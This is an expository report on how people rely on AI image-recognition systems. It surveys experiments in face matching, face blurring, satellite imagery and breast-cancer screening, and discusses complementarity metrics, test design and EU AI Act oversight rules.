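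In the interviews, participants described ways of checking the app's answers that no experimenter had offered. The interviews do not show how often these checks worked, because nobody compared the names that participants accepted or rejected with the correct ones. The participants were active users who had volunteered to be interviewed, so the sample may be missing people who had given up on the app or who never checked its answers.

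### Finding a soldier who may not be there

The website Civil War Photo Sleuth helps people identify soldiers in old portraits. Its face-recognition system searches the site's collection and returns a list of similar faces, and the user decides whether any of them shows the same man. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested an old and a new version of the system on a copy of the site. Their 252 online participants each made eight searches for matches to seven portraits, without knowing which version had produced each list. One portrait came up twice, once with each version.

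Both versions came from Microsoft, one from 2017 and the other from 2021. In a small separate test, the 2021 version found more true matches and ranked them higher. The first two rows below come from searches that returned at least one true match, and the third comes from searches that returned none.

| | 2017 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| True matches that participants found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
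| Accepted faces that were true matches | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Wrong faces accepted when there was no true match | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Participants' rating of accuracy (−100 to 100) | 18.3 | 33.6 |

Participants found slightly more true matches with the new version but were no better at rejecting strangers. When the right man was missing, they accepted about a quarter of the wrong faces. The list may contribute to these errors because it contains every face that scores above 50 per cent. It can therefore include candidates for a man who is not in the collection, and the user has to work out that he is absent. A better face-recognition system may also select strangers who look more like him.

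Participants rated the system as more accurate when they thought they had found more matches. Each face they accepted as another view of the same person was associated with a rating about 24 points higher. A false match could therefore increase a participant's trust in the system, and participants could not discover the mistake because they were not told the right answers.

The participants were not experts, so Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of the real site to keep diaries for two weeks. By then they could switch between the old and new versions. Each user investigated ten photographs of their choice. They preferred the new version for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both equally for 19. The new version returned far fewer faces. Some users found this a relief, but others liked a long list because the right man might be far down it.

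The diaries also contain users' theories about how the system worked, many of them contradictory. One user thought the old version gave extra weight to hats. Another believed the new version read words on the photographs. Such beliefs could affect how people use evidence from outside the face. A user who thinks the system has already read a name on a portrait may see no need to check the name, although the system compared only faces. The diaries record users' preferences and beliefs but not how many soldiers they identified correctly, so the diaries cannot show whether any theory led to mistakes.

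### Too many boxes or too few

Researchers may have to blur every face in a video of daily life before publishing it, because one missed face in a single frame can reveal who someone is. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators draw and correct boxes around faces at their normal hourly pay. The annotators spent 3,466 hours on the task.

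The annotators worked in three groups of 26. One group drew all the boxes by hand. Another corrected boxes from a "restrained" system, which showed only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8 and so tended to miss faces. The third used a "zealous" system, which started from detections with a confidence as low as 0.01 and so tended to mark things that were not faces. Both systems used RetinaFace, a face detector from 2019.

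Xu and colleagues scored the boxes by precision, the share of boxes that contained a face, and recall, the share of faces that had a box. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each annotator first worked through 24 clips of 30 seconds.

| Group | F1, system alone | F1, final boxes | Hours per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained system | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
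| Zealous system | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

Both assisted groups achieved complementarity. The zealous system performed worse alone than the other system, but its users reached the same F1 score as the other system's users in 20 per cent less time and had significantly higher recall. Its errors were easier to correct, because an annotator could delete a false face from a whole clip with two clicks but might have to place and adjust a missing one in frame after frame.

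This supports Gastelum and colleagues' advice to show more doubtful boxes, in an experiment that tested professionals and took their time into account. But the systems differed in more than their confidence thresholds. Xu and colleagues had watched annotators at work and designed the zealous system to remove the boxes that wasted most of their time, such as duplicates and detections lasting only a few frames. The restrained system used a standard method for linking boxes from frame to frame. We therefore cannot tell how much of the time saved came from the extra boxes and how much from the better design. Xu and colleagues also do not report how often people accepted the false boxes they saw.

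The system may have influenced the annotators even after they stopped using it. All three groups later processed 12 more clips by hand. Those who had used the restrained system were slower than both other groups and had lower recall than those who had used the zealous one. Xu and colleagues suggest that after two or three weeks of seeing incomplete boxes, people had come to regard them as good enough. The novices, who lost the most speed, may also have learned awkward working habits from the restrained system, and an hour-long test would miss both these habits and the lowered standards.

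### What analysts think they rely on

Stephen Hood, of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recruited 75 imagery analysts to count four-door saloon cars in four blurry satellite pictures that also contained similar vehicles, a task close to the road analyst's. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), his monograph for the National Intelligence University, reports results for the 47 who finished. They had about eight years' experience on average.

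Everyone saw a count that supposedly came from an AI system. For some it was a single number. Others saw a table of six estimates with statistics on how well each model fitted the data, and had been taught how to pick the best one. Hood had actually drawn the recommended counts at random from a range centred on the right answer. He could then measure two distances:

error = difference between the analyst's count and the right count

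distance from advice = difference between the analyst's count and the recommended count

Analysts who saw the table were more accurate, with an average error of 3.94 compared with 6.06 for the others, but they did not follow the recommended counts measurably more or less closely. Hood treats the table as a better explanation, but its statistics gave no information about the cars in the picture. The six estimates in his sample table ranged from 4 to 26, and seeing such disagreement may simply have led analysts to count carefully.

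The group with the single number said afterwards that they had relied on the system more, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.06) and their counts showed no such difference. People may not know how much an output has influenced them, which is a reason to be cautious about the birdwatchers' accounts too.

The analysts gave no count before they saw the advice, so Hood's measure cannot separate reliance on the advice from agreement with it. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice. Because the recommended counts were random, it cannot show whether analysts could tell a good count from a bad one.

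### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Medical researchers have measured that ability more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

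| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Sandia's nuclear experts had done much better with false boxes around chimneys. Someone who knows both chimneys and cooling towers can easily tell them apart, but choosing the right point on a scale of suspicion is partly a matter of judgement, so a colleague's opinion may sway even an expert.

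A smaller experiment on brain scans fits this explanation. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged 20 scans with and without a system that looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel. The system also marked some harmless features that resemble aneurysms. On scans with these false detections, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the system and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only about three readers in each group, one unusually careful expert could have produced much of the difference between groups.

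A system's feedback can improve people's accuracy overall even if its wrong advice makes them less accurate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* reports how accuracy changed after people saw a system's decision and heatmap. Among all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. If these averages held for any mix of cases, the feedback would improve the whole group's accuracy as long as the system was right more than about 26 per cent of the time, and students' accuracy as long as it was right more than about 42 per cent of the time.

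### Forty-five thousand screening examinations

These experiments included far more errors or disease than a clinic would see. The largest comparison uses ordinary screening examinations instead. In Britain's breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two readers then arbitrate, at some centres only when the first two disagree and at others for every recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a Google system replaces the second reader.

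The researchers took past examinations of 45,602 women from two London centres and used records from the next 39 months to identify who had cancer at the time or developed it later. They compared the original two readers with a pair made up of the first reader and the system. In both arrangements, 22 professional readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it. They made 8,732 arbitration decisions, none of which affected a patient's care.

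After arbitration, the two arrangements did about equally well. The one with the system recalled 49.2 per cent of the women with cancer and did not recall 96.8 per cent of those without it. With two people, the figures were 48.0 and 96.5 per cent. The percentages for women with cancer look low because they count women whose cancer came to light only later. The system cut the number of ordinary readings by 46 per cent, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53 per cent.

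The equal totals don't show what happened to the system's flags. The counts below come from the published percentages. "Flagged" means that at least one of the first two readers wanted to recall the woman, and "recalled" means that she was still on the list after arbitration.

| | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and system: flagged | Person and system: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
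| Cancer found at that screening | 352 | 326 (93%) | 349 | 325 (93%) |
| Cancer found later | 51 | 21 (41%) | 124 | 31 (25%) |
| No cancer found | 3,900 | 1,570 (40%) | 5,300 | 1,440 (27%) |

With the system's help, the first readings flagged more than twice as many of the women whose cancers appeared later, but arbitration then removed three-quarters of these flags. The arbitrators upheld them no more often than they upheld flags on women who had no cancer, so they seem to have been almost unable to tell right flags from wrong ones when a cancer was not yet obvious. The same was true when both first readers were human.

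Only some of these rejections can fairly be called under-reliance. Warren and colleagues examined 93 women with cancer whom the system had correctly flagged and the arbitrators had overruled. Experts had marked the position of the cancer for 84 of them. In 36 of these cases, the system had not located the cancer correctly. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside the system's box was right about the box, although the decision was wrong for the woman. In the other 48 cases, the system had correctly marked at least one cancer, and for 24 of these women it had drawn no other boxes to distract from it. A researcher who scores only the final label will not distinguish these two kinds of rejection.

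Readers also used evidence from outside the image. Many women had earlier mammograms, which let a reader see whether a suspicious patch was new. Of the 93 overruled cases, 75 per cent had earlier images, compared with 51 per cent of all the arbitrated cases in that arrangement. In about two-thirds of the overruled cases with earlier images, readers said that those images had changed the decision. A patch that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so this is a reasonable check, and it probably helped to remove many false alarms. But like the birdwatchers' rule about rare species, it can be wrong in the cases that matter most, and it may have led readers to dismiss some slow-growing cancers.

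The comparison of outcomes is strong because both arrangements were applied to the same women, but the causes of those outcomes are less certain. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the system's assessment in 87 per cent of the 93 cases, but nobody varied the boxes, the explanations or the access to earlier images, so we do not know which of these changes would have altered a decision. One row of the table also favours the human readers, since a cancer counts as "found at that screening" only if the original human process found it.

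*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which a live screening service used an AI system as an extra check, so the readers' decisions affected real patients. The system flagged 1,345 examinations, 12.4 per cent of the total, for another look. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms. About 90 per cent of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

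According to the article, this suggests that the readers were willing and able to override the system. They were plainly willing, but whether they were able depends on how many of the other 1,290 women turn out to have had cancer, and the London results are a reason to wait for that number. With this arrangement, the readers found 11 additional cancers that a live service without the system's extra flags would have missed at that point. The trial does not show how much of this was due to the system, the seniority of the readers, or simply looking again.

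### Why rare targets make errors harder to catch

Only 11 of GEMINI's 1,345 flags, about one in 122, led to a diagnosis. On current evidence, a reader who dismissed every flag would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Comparing the same readers when cancers are common and when they are rare helps show how such a low rate affects reliance.

For *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) chose 220 women, including 85 with cancer so that there would be enough cancers to study. Either a radiologist or a commercial system, Breast-SlimView, read the mammograms first and drew boxes on them. Four other radiologists then made the final decisions and could keep, remove or add boxes. Together they judged 1,760 first readings, each of one breast.

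| First reading | Number | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, rightly flagged | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Cancer, missed | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| No cancer, wrongly flagged | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| No cancer, rightly not flagged | 998 | 943 (94%) |

The second readers rejected the system's flags more readily than their colleagues'. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the system had made that reading, mainly because people removed more of its false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the system. Decisions that began with the system were still less accurate overall (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for those that began with a radiologist), because the system made so many more false alarms that more errors remained even after people had corrected a larger share of them.

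In this collection, 316 of the 710 flags (45 per cent) were correct. Sossavi and colleagues assume that only 0.6 per cent of breasts contain cancer in ordinary screening. At that rate, if the first readers performed as before, 1,000 breasts would produce about 5 correct flags and 281 wrong ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be correct, even though the system and the pictures of cancer were the same.

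There were about 1.2 wrong flags for every right one in the collection, and there would be about 55 in screening. A sensible reader would therefore demand stronger evidence before accepting a flag. If the reader weighed the harm of a missed cancer against that of a false alarm exactly as before, the evidence would have to be about 44 times as strong. From the table, the second readers' d′ for the flags was about 1.7. With the same d′ and the stricter threshold, they would reject nearly all of the wrong flags but accept only about a third of the right ones, instead of 96 per cent.

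So people can miss a system's rare correct warnings without being careless or prejudiced against it. They could avoid this only by getting better at telling correct flags from false ones, or by treating a missed cancer as much worse than a needless recall. Screening services do take missed cancers very seriously, which is why readers accept more flags than this calculation would suggest if both mistakes mattered equally.

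Missed cancers in unflagged breasts are even rarer. In the same 1,000 breasts, the first reader would leave about 714 unflagged, and on average fewer than one of these would contain a cancer. A second reader would have to search about 840 unflagged breasts to find one. It is hard to keep searching carefully for something that almost never appears, and a long run of correct "no cancer" readings gives the second reader good reason to search less.

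Rare targets also slow learning. A screening reader who dismisses a correct flag may find out two or three years later, if at all, and cannot learn from so few corrections where the system is reliable.

For the same reason, lowering a detector's threshold is less attractive here than it was for blurring faces, where faces appeared throughout the videos and deleting a false detection took two clicks. In GEMINI, a simulated stricter setting would have produced 896 flags instead of 1,345 and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser setting therefore added 449 reviews to flag one more cancer. A hospital may well think the extra reviews worthwhile, but an analyst checking a minor road might not.

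Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to reflect ordinary screening by giving each healthy breast more weight. They estimate that 208 in every 1,000 examinations would lead to a recall when the system read first, and 168 when a person did. The adjustment changes the mix of cases but assumes that readers would treat each case as they had in the experiment. Readers who know that cancer is common among their cases have good reason to accept flags that they would reject in a clinic, so ordinary screening would probably produce fewer recalls and more missed cancers than the adjusted results suggest.

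## How to test the person and the system together

A road authority that wants to know how well its analysts work with a detector needs three scores: the analysts' accuracy alone, the detector's accuracy alone, and the analysts' accuracy when they use the detector. All three should come from the same images. Otherwise, the analysts could score worse alone only because they got foggier photographs.

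Joint performance can be an improvement in two senses. People may do better with the system than without it, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call human augmentation. The stricter standard is complementarity, which they call "human–AI synergy". As differences in accuracy:

augmentation = joint accuracy − person's accuracy alone

complementarity gain = joint accuracy − the higher of the person's and the system's accuracy alone

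The hypothetical analyst from the section on measurement scored nine points higher with the system than without it, but one point lower than the system alone, so her complementarity gain is minus one. A researcher who never scored the system alone would see only the nine-point improvement and report a success.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments and provided 370 comparisons. To combine different measures of performance, they converted each difference into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

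The same three researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them to a running analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The table shows both sets of averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
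| Joint performance against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, the systems helped people, but people and systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no experiments, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, the 2026 average for complementarity comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters had not scored the AI alone.

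The newer analysis is also less relevant to object recognition because it leaves out simple classifiers and simulated systems, which excludes most of the kinds of experiment described in earlier sections. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

The averages also conceal very large differences between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, complementarity depended mostly on who was better alone. When people were better than the system, g was 0.46, and when the system was better, it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to follow the system. They give an example in which the same experimenters used the same kind of display for two tasks:

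| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The system was equally accurate in both tasks, but joint accuracy differed by 21 points.

The analyst may still be better off with a more accurate detector, even if it lowers the complementarity gain. Suppose a new bird classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and people using it are right 93 per cent of the time. The gain falls from nine points to minus two, but the final labels are more accurate than before. A negative gain shows that using the system alone would have been more accurate, but it doesn't show that the decisions were poor.

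Object recognition is what Vaccaro and colleagues call a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Complementarity averaged −0.27 in decision tasks and 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or a picture. The difference between the two was statistically significant, although the 0.19 could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the system's confidence did not significantly change complementarity.

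The average loss may also depend on when the experiments were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023. The experiments vary so much that a road authority cannot use any of these averages to predict how its own detector and analysts will perform together.

### Objections to the benchmark

Some researchers doubt that the better of the two is the right standard. In a review included in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 analysis, one referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors. Average performance is a poor measure of those errors. A person who catches one disastrous error in a thousand may be worth having even if she makes the average slightly worse.

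Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that people could be worth including for this reason, and suggested measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is. They also noted that augmentation is the more useful measure where the decision can't be left to the system for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the analyst has to sign off every label, the authority can't use the system alone. The system's accuracy on its own is still worth measuring, because it shows how much accuracy is lost in the review.

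Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four further objections:

- Complementarity has little theory behind it. Existing accounts do not explain how people compare the two answers and combine them.
- Researchers can calculate it only when they know the right answers, so it cannot tell an analyst what to do with the photograph in front of her. It may also disappear when developers update the system or users learn more about it.
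- It is relative. If a person is right 40 per cent of the time, a system 45 per cent and the two together 50 per cent, they achieve complementarity while getting half the answers wrong.
- It ignores the size and cost of the gain. An improvement of a tenth of a point counts as complementarity even if it doubles the time spent on each image.

Ferrario and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat past complementarity as one sign that a process is reliable, alongside evidence about fairness, stability and the effort required. The last three objections seem to be good reasons to report more than a yes or no, such as absolute accuracy and time, but they are not reasons to leave out the comparison.

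Another objection is that the experiments rarely let participants find out when the system was wrong, which people need to know to learn when to believe it. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 trials.

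Average complementarity was 0.12 in experiments with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among experiments that showed explanations, where the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment compared feedback with no feedback, so the papers that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The result is a reason to test feedback directly, but it does not show that an analyst who rarely learns the correct answer would do as well as participants who always did.

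The benchmark can also be too high by chance. Suppose the analyst and the detector are each right on 80 per cent of photographs in the long run. In a short test, one will probably score a little above 80 by luck, and the benchmark is the higher of the two scores. If the analyst and detector working together are also right 80 per cent of the time, they will then seem to fall short. This matters mainly when the two are about equally accurate and the test has few images.

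### Designing a test that crosses scene and correctness

Much of the design can follow a face-matching study by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*. They asked people to judge whether two photographs, cropped to remove clothing and background, showed the same man. In the first of three experiments, 94 people judged four blocks of 48 pairs, one block without help and three with predictions from FaceNet, a 2015 network that was right on about 93 per cent of the pairs. The researchers rotated the blocks among the conditions and randomised the order of the pairs for each person.

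People did better with FaceNet's predictions than without them, but as a group they did not beat FaceNet alone. The design was better suited to these comparisons than to measuring over-reliance. Each block contained only three or four wrong predictions, so one decision could change a person's score on them by 25 percentage points or more.

For the road analyst, a test could run as follows.

Participants should be people who label road photographs, or who will do so after the training included in the test. Their skill can change the result. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied volunteers who judged whether blood vessels in video clips were flowing or blocked. Novices improved with the system's help but remained less accurate than the system. Highly skilled people usually kept or improved their accuracy. Results varied most among people about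 as accurate as the system, and some of them got worse.

Suppose the researcher selects 120 objects, 60 vehicles and 60 things that resemble them, such as boulders and sheds. She prepares three images of each object, one in a normal scene, one with the context removed and one in a misleading scene, which makes 360 images. In the misleading scenes, a boulder might appear on a road and a car in a field of boulders. She makes the misleading images by pasting objects into new scenes, so she also pastes the objects into new, fitting scenes for the normal images, so that pasting affects both.

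The test should pair every kind of scene with both correct and wrong labels, which gives six combinations. Each image therefore needs two versions, one with the correct label and one with a wrong label. If the system is to be right 80 per cent of the time in every kind of scene, each participant sees 40 objects in each kind, 32 with correct labels and 8 with wrong ones. No participant sees the same object twice. With 15 lists, the researcher can rotate the objects so that each appears in every kind of scene and has a wrong label on one list in five. Testing 150 participants would give 1,200 responses to wrong labels in each kind of scene.

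Another 60 people, randomly assigned from the same pool, label the images without seeing the system's output. Their answers give the score for people alone and show which images are hard. Because this group is separate, the main group can see the system's label at once, as the analyst would at work.

Each participant should see the three kinds of scene mixed together in random order. If all the misleading scenes came in one block, participants might notice the pattern and become suspicious of the whole block. If that block came last, they would also be more tired. The researcher should tell participants the right answers only if analysts normally learn them.

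**The mix of objects may affect people's answers.** Kokje and colleagues found that changing how many pairs showed different people changed participants' tendency to choose one answer, but not their overall performance. Half of the 120 objects in this test are vehicles, so applying the results to a road where vehicles are rare would require a separate test or an estimate of how people's thresholds would shift.

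**Analyse people and images together.** The 1,200 responses are not 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. One person may accept every label, and one boulder may look so much like a car that it fools almost everybody. Kokje and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between images. For this test, it could take the form:

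log-odds of accepting = baseline + scene + correctness + (scene × correctness) + person + image

The "scene × correctness" term matters most because it shows whether people find it harder to tell correct labels from wrong ones in some scenes. The "scene" term alone shows only whether they accept more labels in some scenes than in others.

**Record time and costs.** The researcher should time each answer and decide before the test how much worse a missed vehicle is than a false alarm. She can then calculate:

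total cost = missed vehicles × cost of each + false alarms × cost of each + time spent × cost of time

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The system labels 80 per cent of the images correctly in each condition. There are only two labels, so anyone who rejects a wrong label gets the right answer.

| | Normal context | Removed context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 90% | 85% | 92% |
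| Wrong labels accepted | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| All labels accepted | 80% | 79% | 88.6% |
| Joint accuracy | 84% | 77% | 78.6% |
| System alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Total acceptance combines accepted correct labels with accepted wrong ones:

- Normal: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80
- Removed: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.79
- Misleading: 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.886

Joint accuracy follows from the earlier formula for final accuracy:

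- Normal: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84
- Removed: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.77
- Misleading: 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.786

When the context is removed, joint accuracy falls by seven points, to below the system's own 80 per cent. Acceptance falls by only one point, from 80 to 79 per cent, so a researcher who recorded only acceptance would miss the change in how people rely on the system. In every 100 normal images, people correct 12 of the system's errors and reject 8 of its correct labels. With the context removed, they correct 9 errors and reject 12 correct labels, so their review adds more errors than it removes.

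In misleading scenes, people accept far more labels, including three-quarters of the wrong ones. A questionnaire might record this only as growing trust. Their d′, which measures how well they tell correct labels from wrong ones, falls from 1.53 in normal scenes to 0.91 with the context removed and 0.73 in misleading scenes. Their c hardly changes when the context is removed (from −0.51 to −0.58), but falls to −1.04 in misleading scenes, which means they lean much more towards accepting labels.

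The regression would show the same loss of discrimination as a drop in the odds ratio. In normal scenes, the odds that people accept a correct label are 13.5 times the odds that they accept a wrong one. The ratio falls to 4.6 when the context is removed and to 3.8 when it is misleading.

Suppose that people without help are right on 78 per cent of the normal images, 65 per cent of those without context and 55 per cent of the misleading ones. Compared with people alone, people using the system improve most in misleading scenes, where accuracy rises by 23.6 points, but the pair achieves complementarity only in normal scenes. In misleading scenes, the authority would get slightly more right answers by using the system's labels without review.

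That verdict could still change if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that, in 100 images with the context removed, half of which contain a vehicle, the system misses 10 vehicles and raises 10 false alarms. People using it miss 7 vehicles and raise 16 false alarms, making 23 errors to the system's 20. If a missed vehicle is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system's errors are as bad as 110 false alarms and theirs are as bad as 86. Having people review the images is then better despite the extra errors, before counting their time. At 10 seconds an image, the review takes about 17 minutes, so it is worth doing if spending that time is less bad than 24 false alarms.

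### Why a second test should let accuracy vary

If the test keeps the system's accuracy at 80 per cent in every scene, any difference in joint accuracy between scenes comes from the people. A real detector usually becomes less accurate when the scene changes, so a second test should show people its actual output for each of the 360 images.

The results could differ greatly even if people behaved the same way. Suppose the detector's accuracy is 80 per cent in normal scenes, 70 per cent with the context removed and 50 per cent in misleading scenes, and people accept correct and wrong labels at the same rates as before.

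| | Normal context | Removed context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78% | 65% | 55% |
| System alone | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Joint accuracy | 84% | 73% | 58.5% |

The pair now achieves complementarity in every condition, because the detector makes more errors for people to correct and gives fewer correct labels for them to reject. But joint accuracy in misleading scenes has dropped from 78.6 to 58.5 per cent. The authority would be wrong to be reassured by complementarity here or to rely on the 78.6 per cent from the fixed test.

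An overall average could hide this too. If 90 per cent of the authority's photographs are normal, 5 per cent lack context and 5 per cent are misleading, overall joint accuracy is about 82 per cent.

In practice, people would probably behave differently. They might grow suspicious after seeing more errors, or the detector's real errors might be the ones that also fool people. The researcher can check by comparing the two tests. If people accept 75 per cent of the wrong labels she assigned but 90 per cent of the detector's own errors in misleading scenes, the detector's errors are probably harder to spot.

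People using a system may do no better than the system alone on examples unlike those it was trained on, which would include many misleading scenes. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and co-authors that found this on three difficult tasks, although people are often expected to help most with unfamiliar examples.

The first test is still needed alongside the second, because a real detector tends to mislabel different kinds of picture from the ones it labels correctly. To compare how people respond to a correct and a wrong label on the same picture, researchers have to assign the labels themselves, as in the first test.

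### Testing the model alone or testing both

Developers have good reasons to test models without people. Once they have a set of labelled images, they can test every new version on it cheaply, usually get the same score when they repeat a test, and compare detectors from different companies. They can also score each kind of scene separately and find weaknesses before analysts have to deal with them.

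A joint test takes far more time. According to the statistical plan for FRACT-AI, a fracture study listed in the ISRCTN trial registry as *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis*, 18 clinicians and 500 X-rays would give an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in accuracy. If every clinician reads every image with and without help, that is 18,000 readings, or 300 hours at a minute each. The test outlined above needs 25,200 answers, or 105 hours at 15 seconds each, and the result applies to only one screen design and one group of users. Developers may also replace the detector before the researcher finishes.

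The main argument for testing the person and the system together is that equally accurate models can lead to different decisions. Inkpen and colleagues simulated three assistants with the same accuracy. One missed more blocked vessels, another raised more false alarms, and the third was tuned between the two. Because participants were already good at recognising flowing vessels, they could easily reject the false alarms from an assistant tuned to miss fewer blockages, and their accuracy improved.

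A more accurate detector could even help an analyst less. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring on people who count the same evidence twice. If the analyst thinks a shape is a vehicle because it is on a road, and the detector labels it a vehicle for the same reason, the detector's agreement should not make her more confident. A slightly less accurate detector that used different evidence could help her more. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring directly what information in one party's decisions the other has not used.

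Before running a full joint test, researchers can estimate the possible benefit by checking how often people and the system make errors on the same items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) does this for 3,957 items from eight datasets. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of them. Groups of unaided people were right on a further 12.7 per cent that the AI got wrong, so a process that always chose the correct answer when either had it would reach 78.0 per cent.

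None of the methods tested reached that potential consistently. People who worked with assistance also corrected fewer of the AI's errors. Separate answers therefore cannot show that people will achieve a possible gain. They can show when no gain is possible, in which case a joint test may be a waste of money.

Mathematical models have the same limit. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports average errors of 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points in its predictions of team accuracy on two collections of object images. Such predictions could help a developer choose which detectors to test with people. They would be less useful for a new screen design or a new kind of misleading scene, because nobody has yet measured how people respond to it.

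A sensible compromise is to test every version of the model alone, scoring each kind of scene separately, and to run joint tests less often. Between joint tests, the developer can combine the model's new accuracy with the old acceptance rates, as in the example above. This is no longer reasonable once the model makes different kinds of errors, the screen changes or a different group of people starts using the system.

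### What official rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. The article does not set how accurate the person and system must be together, or require an experiment in which the system gives wrong outputs.

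People may follow a system's mistakes even when they know it can fail. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's duty to make people aware of this bias is also hard to enforce, and its focus on providers does not adequately address a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Testing how people respond to both correct and wrong outputs would provide better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in a manual.

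The requirement does not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The deadline for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The new deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

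The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic testing and for designs that let operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not by itself govern software that only labels photographs for an analyst.

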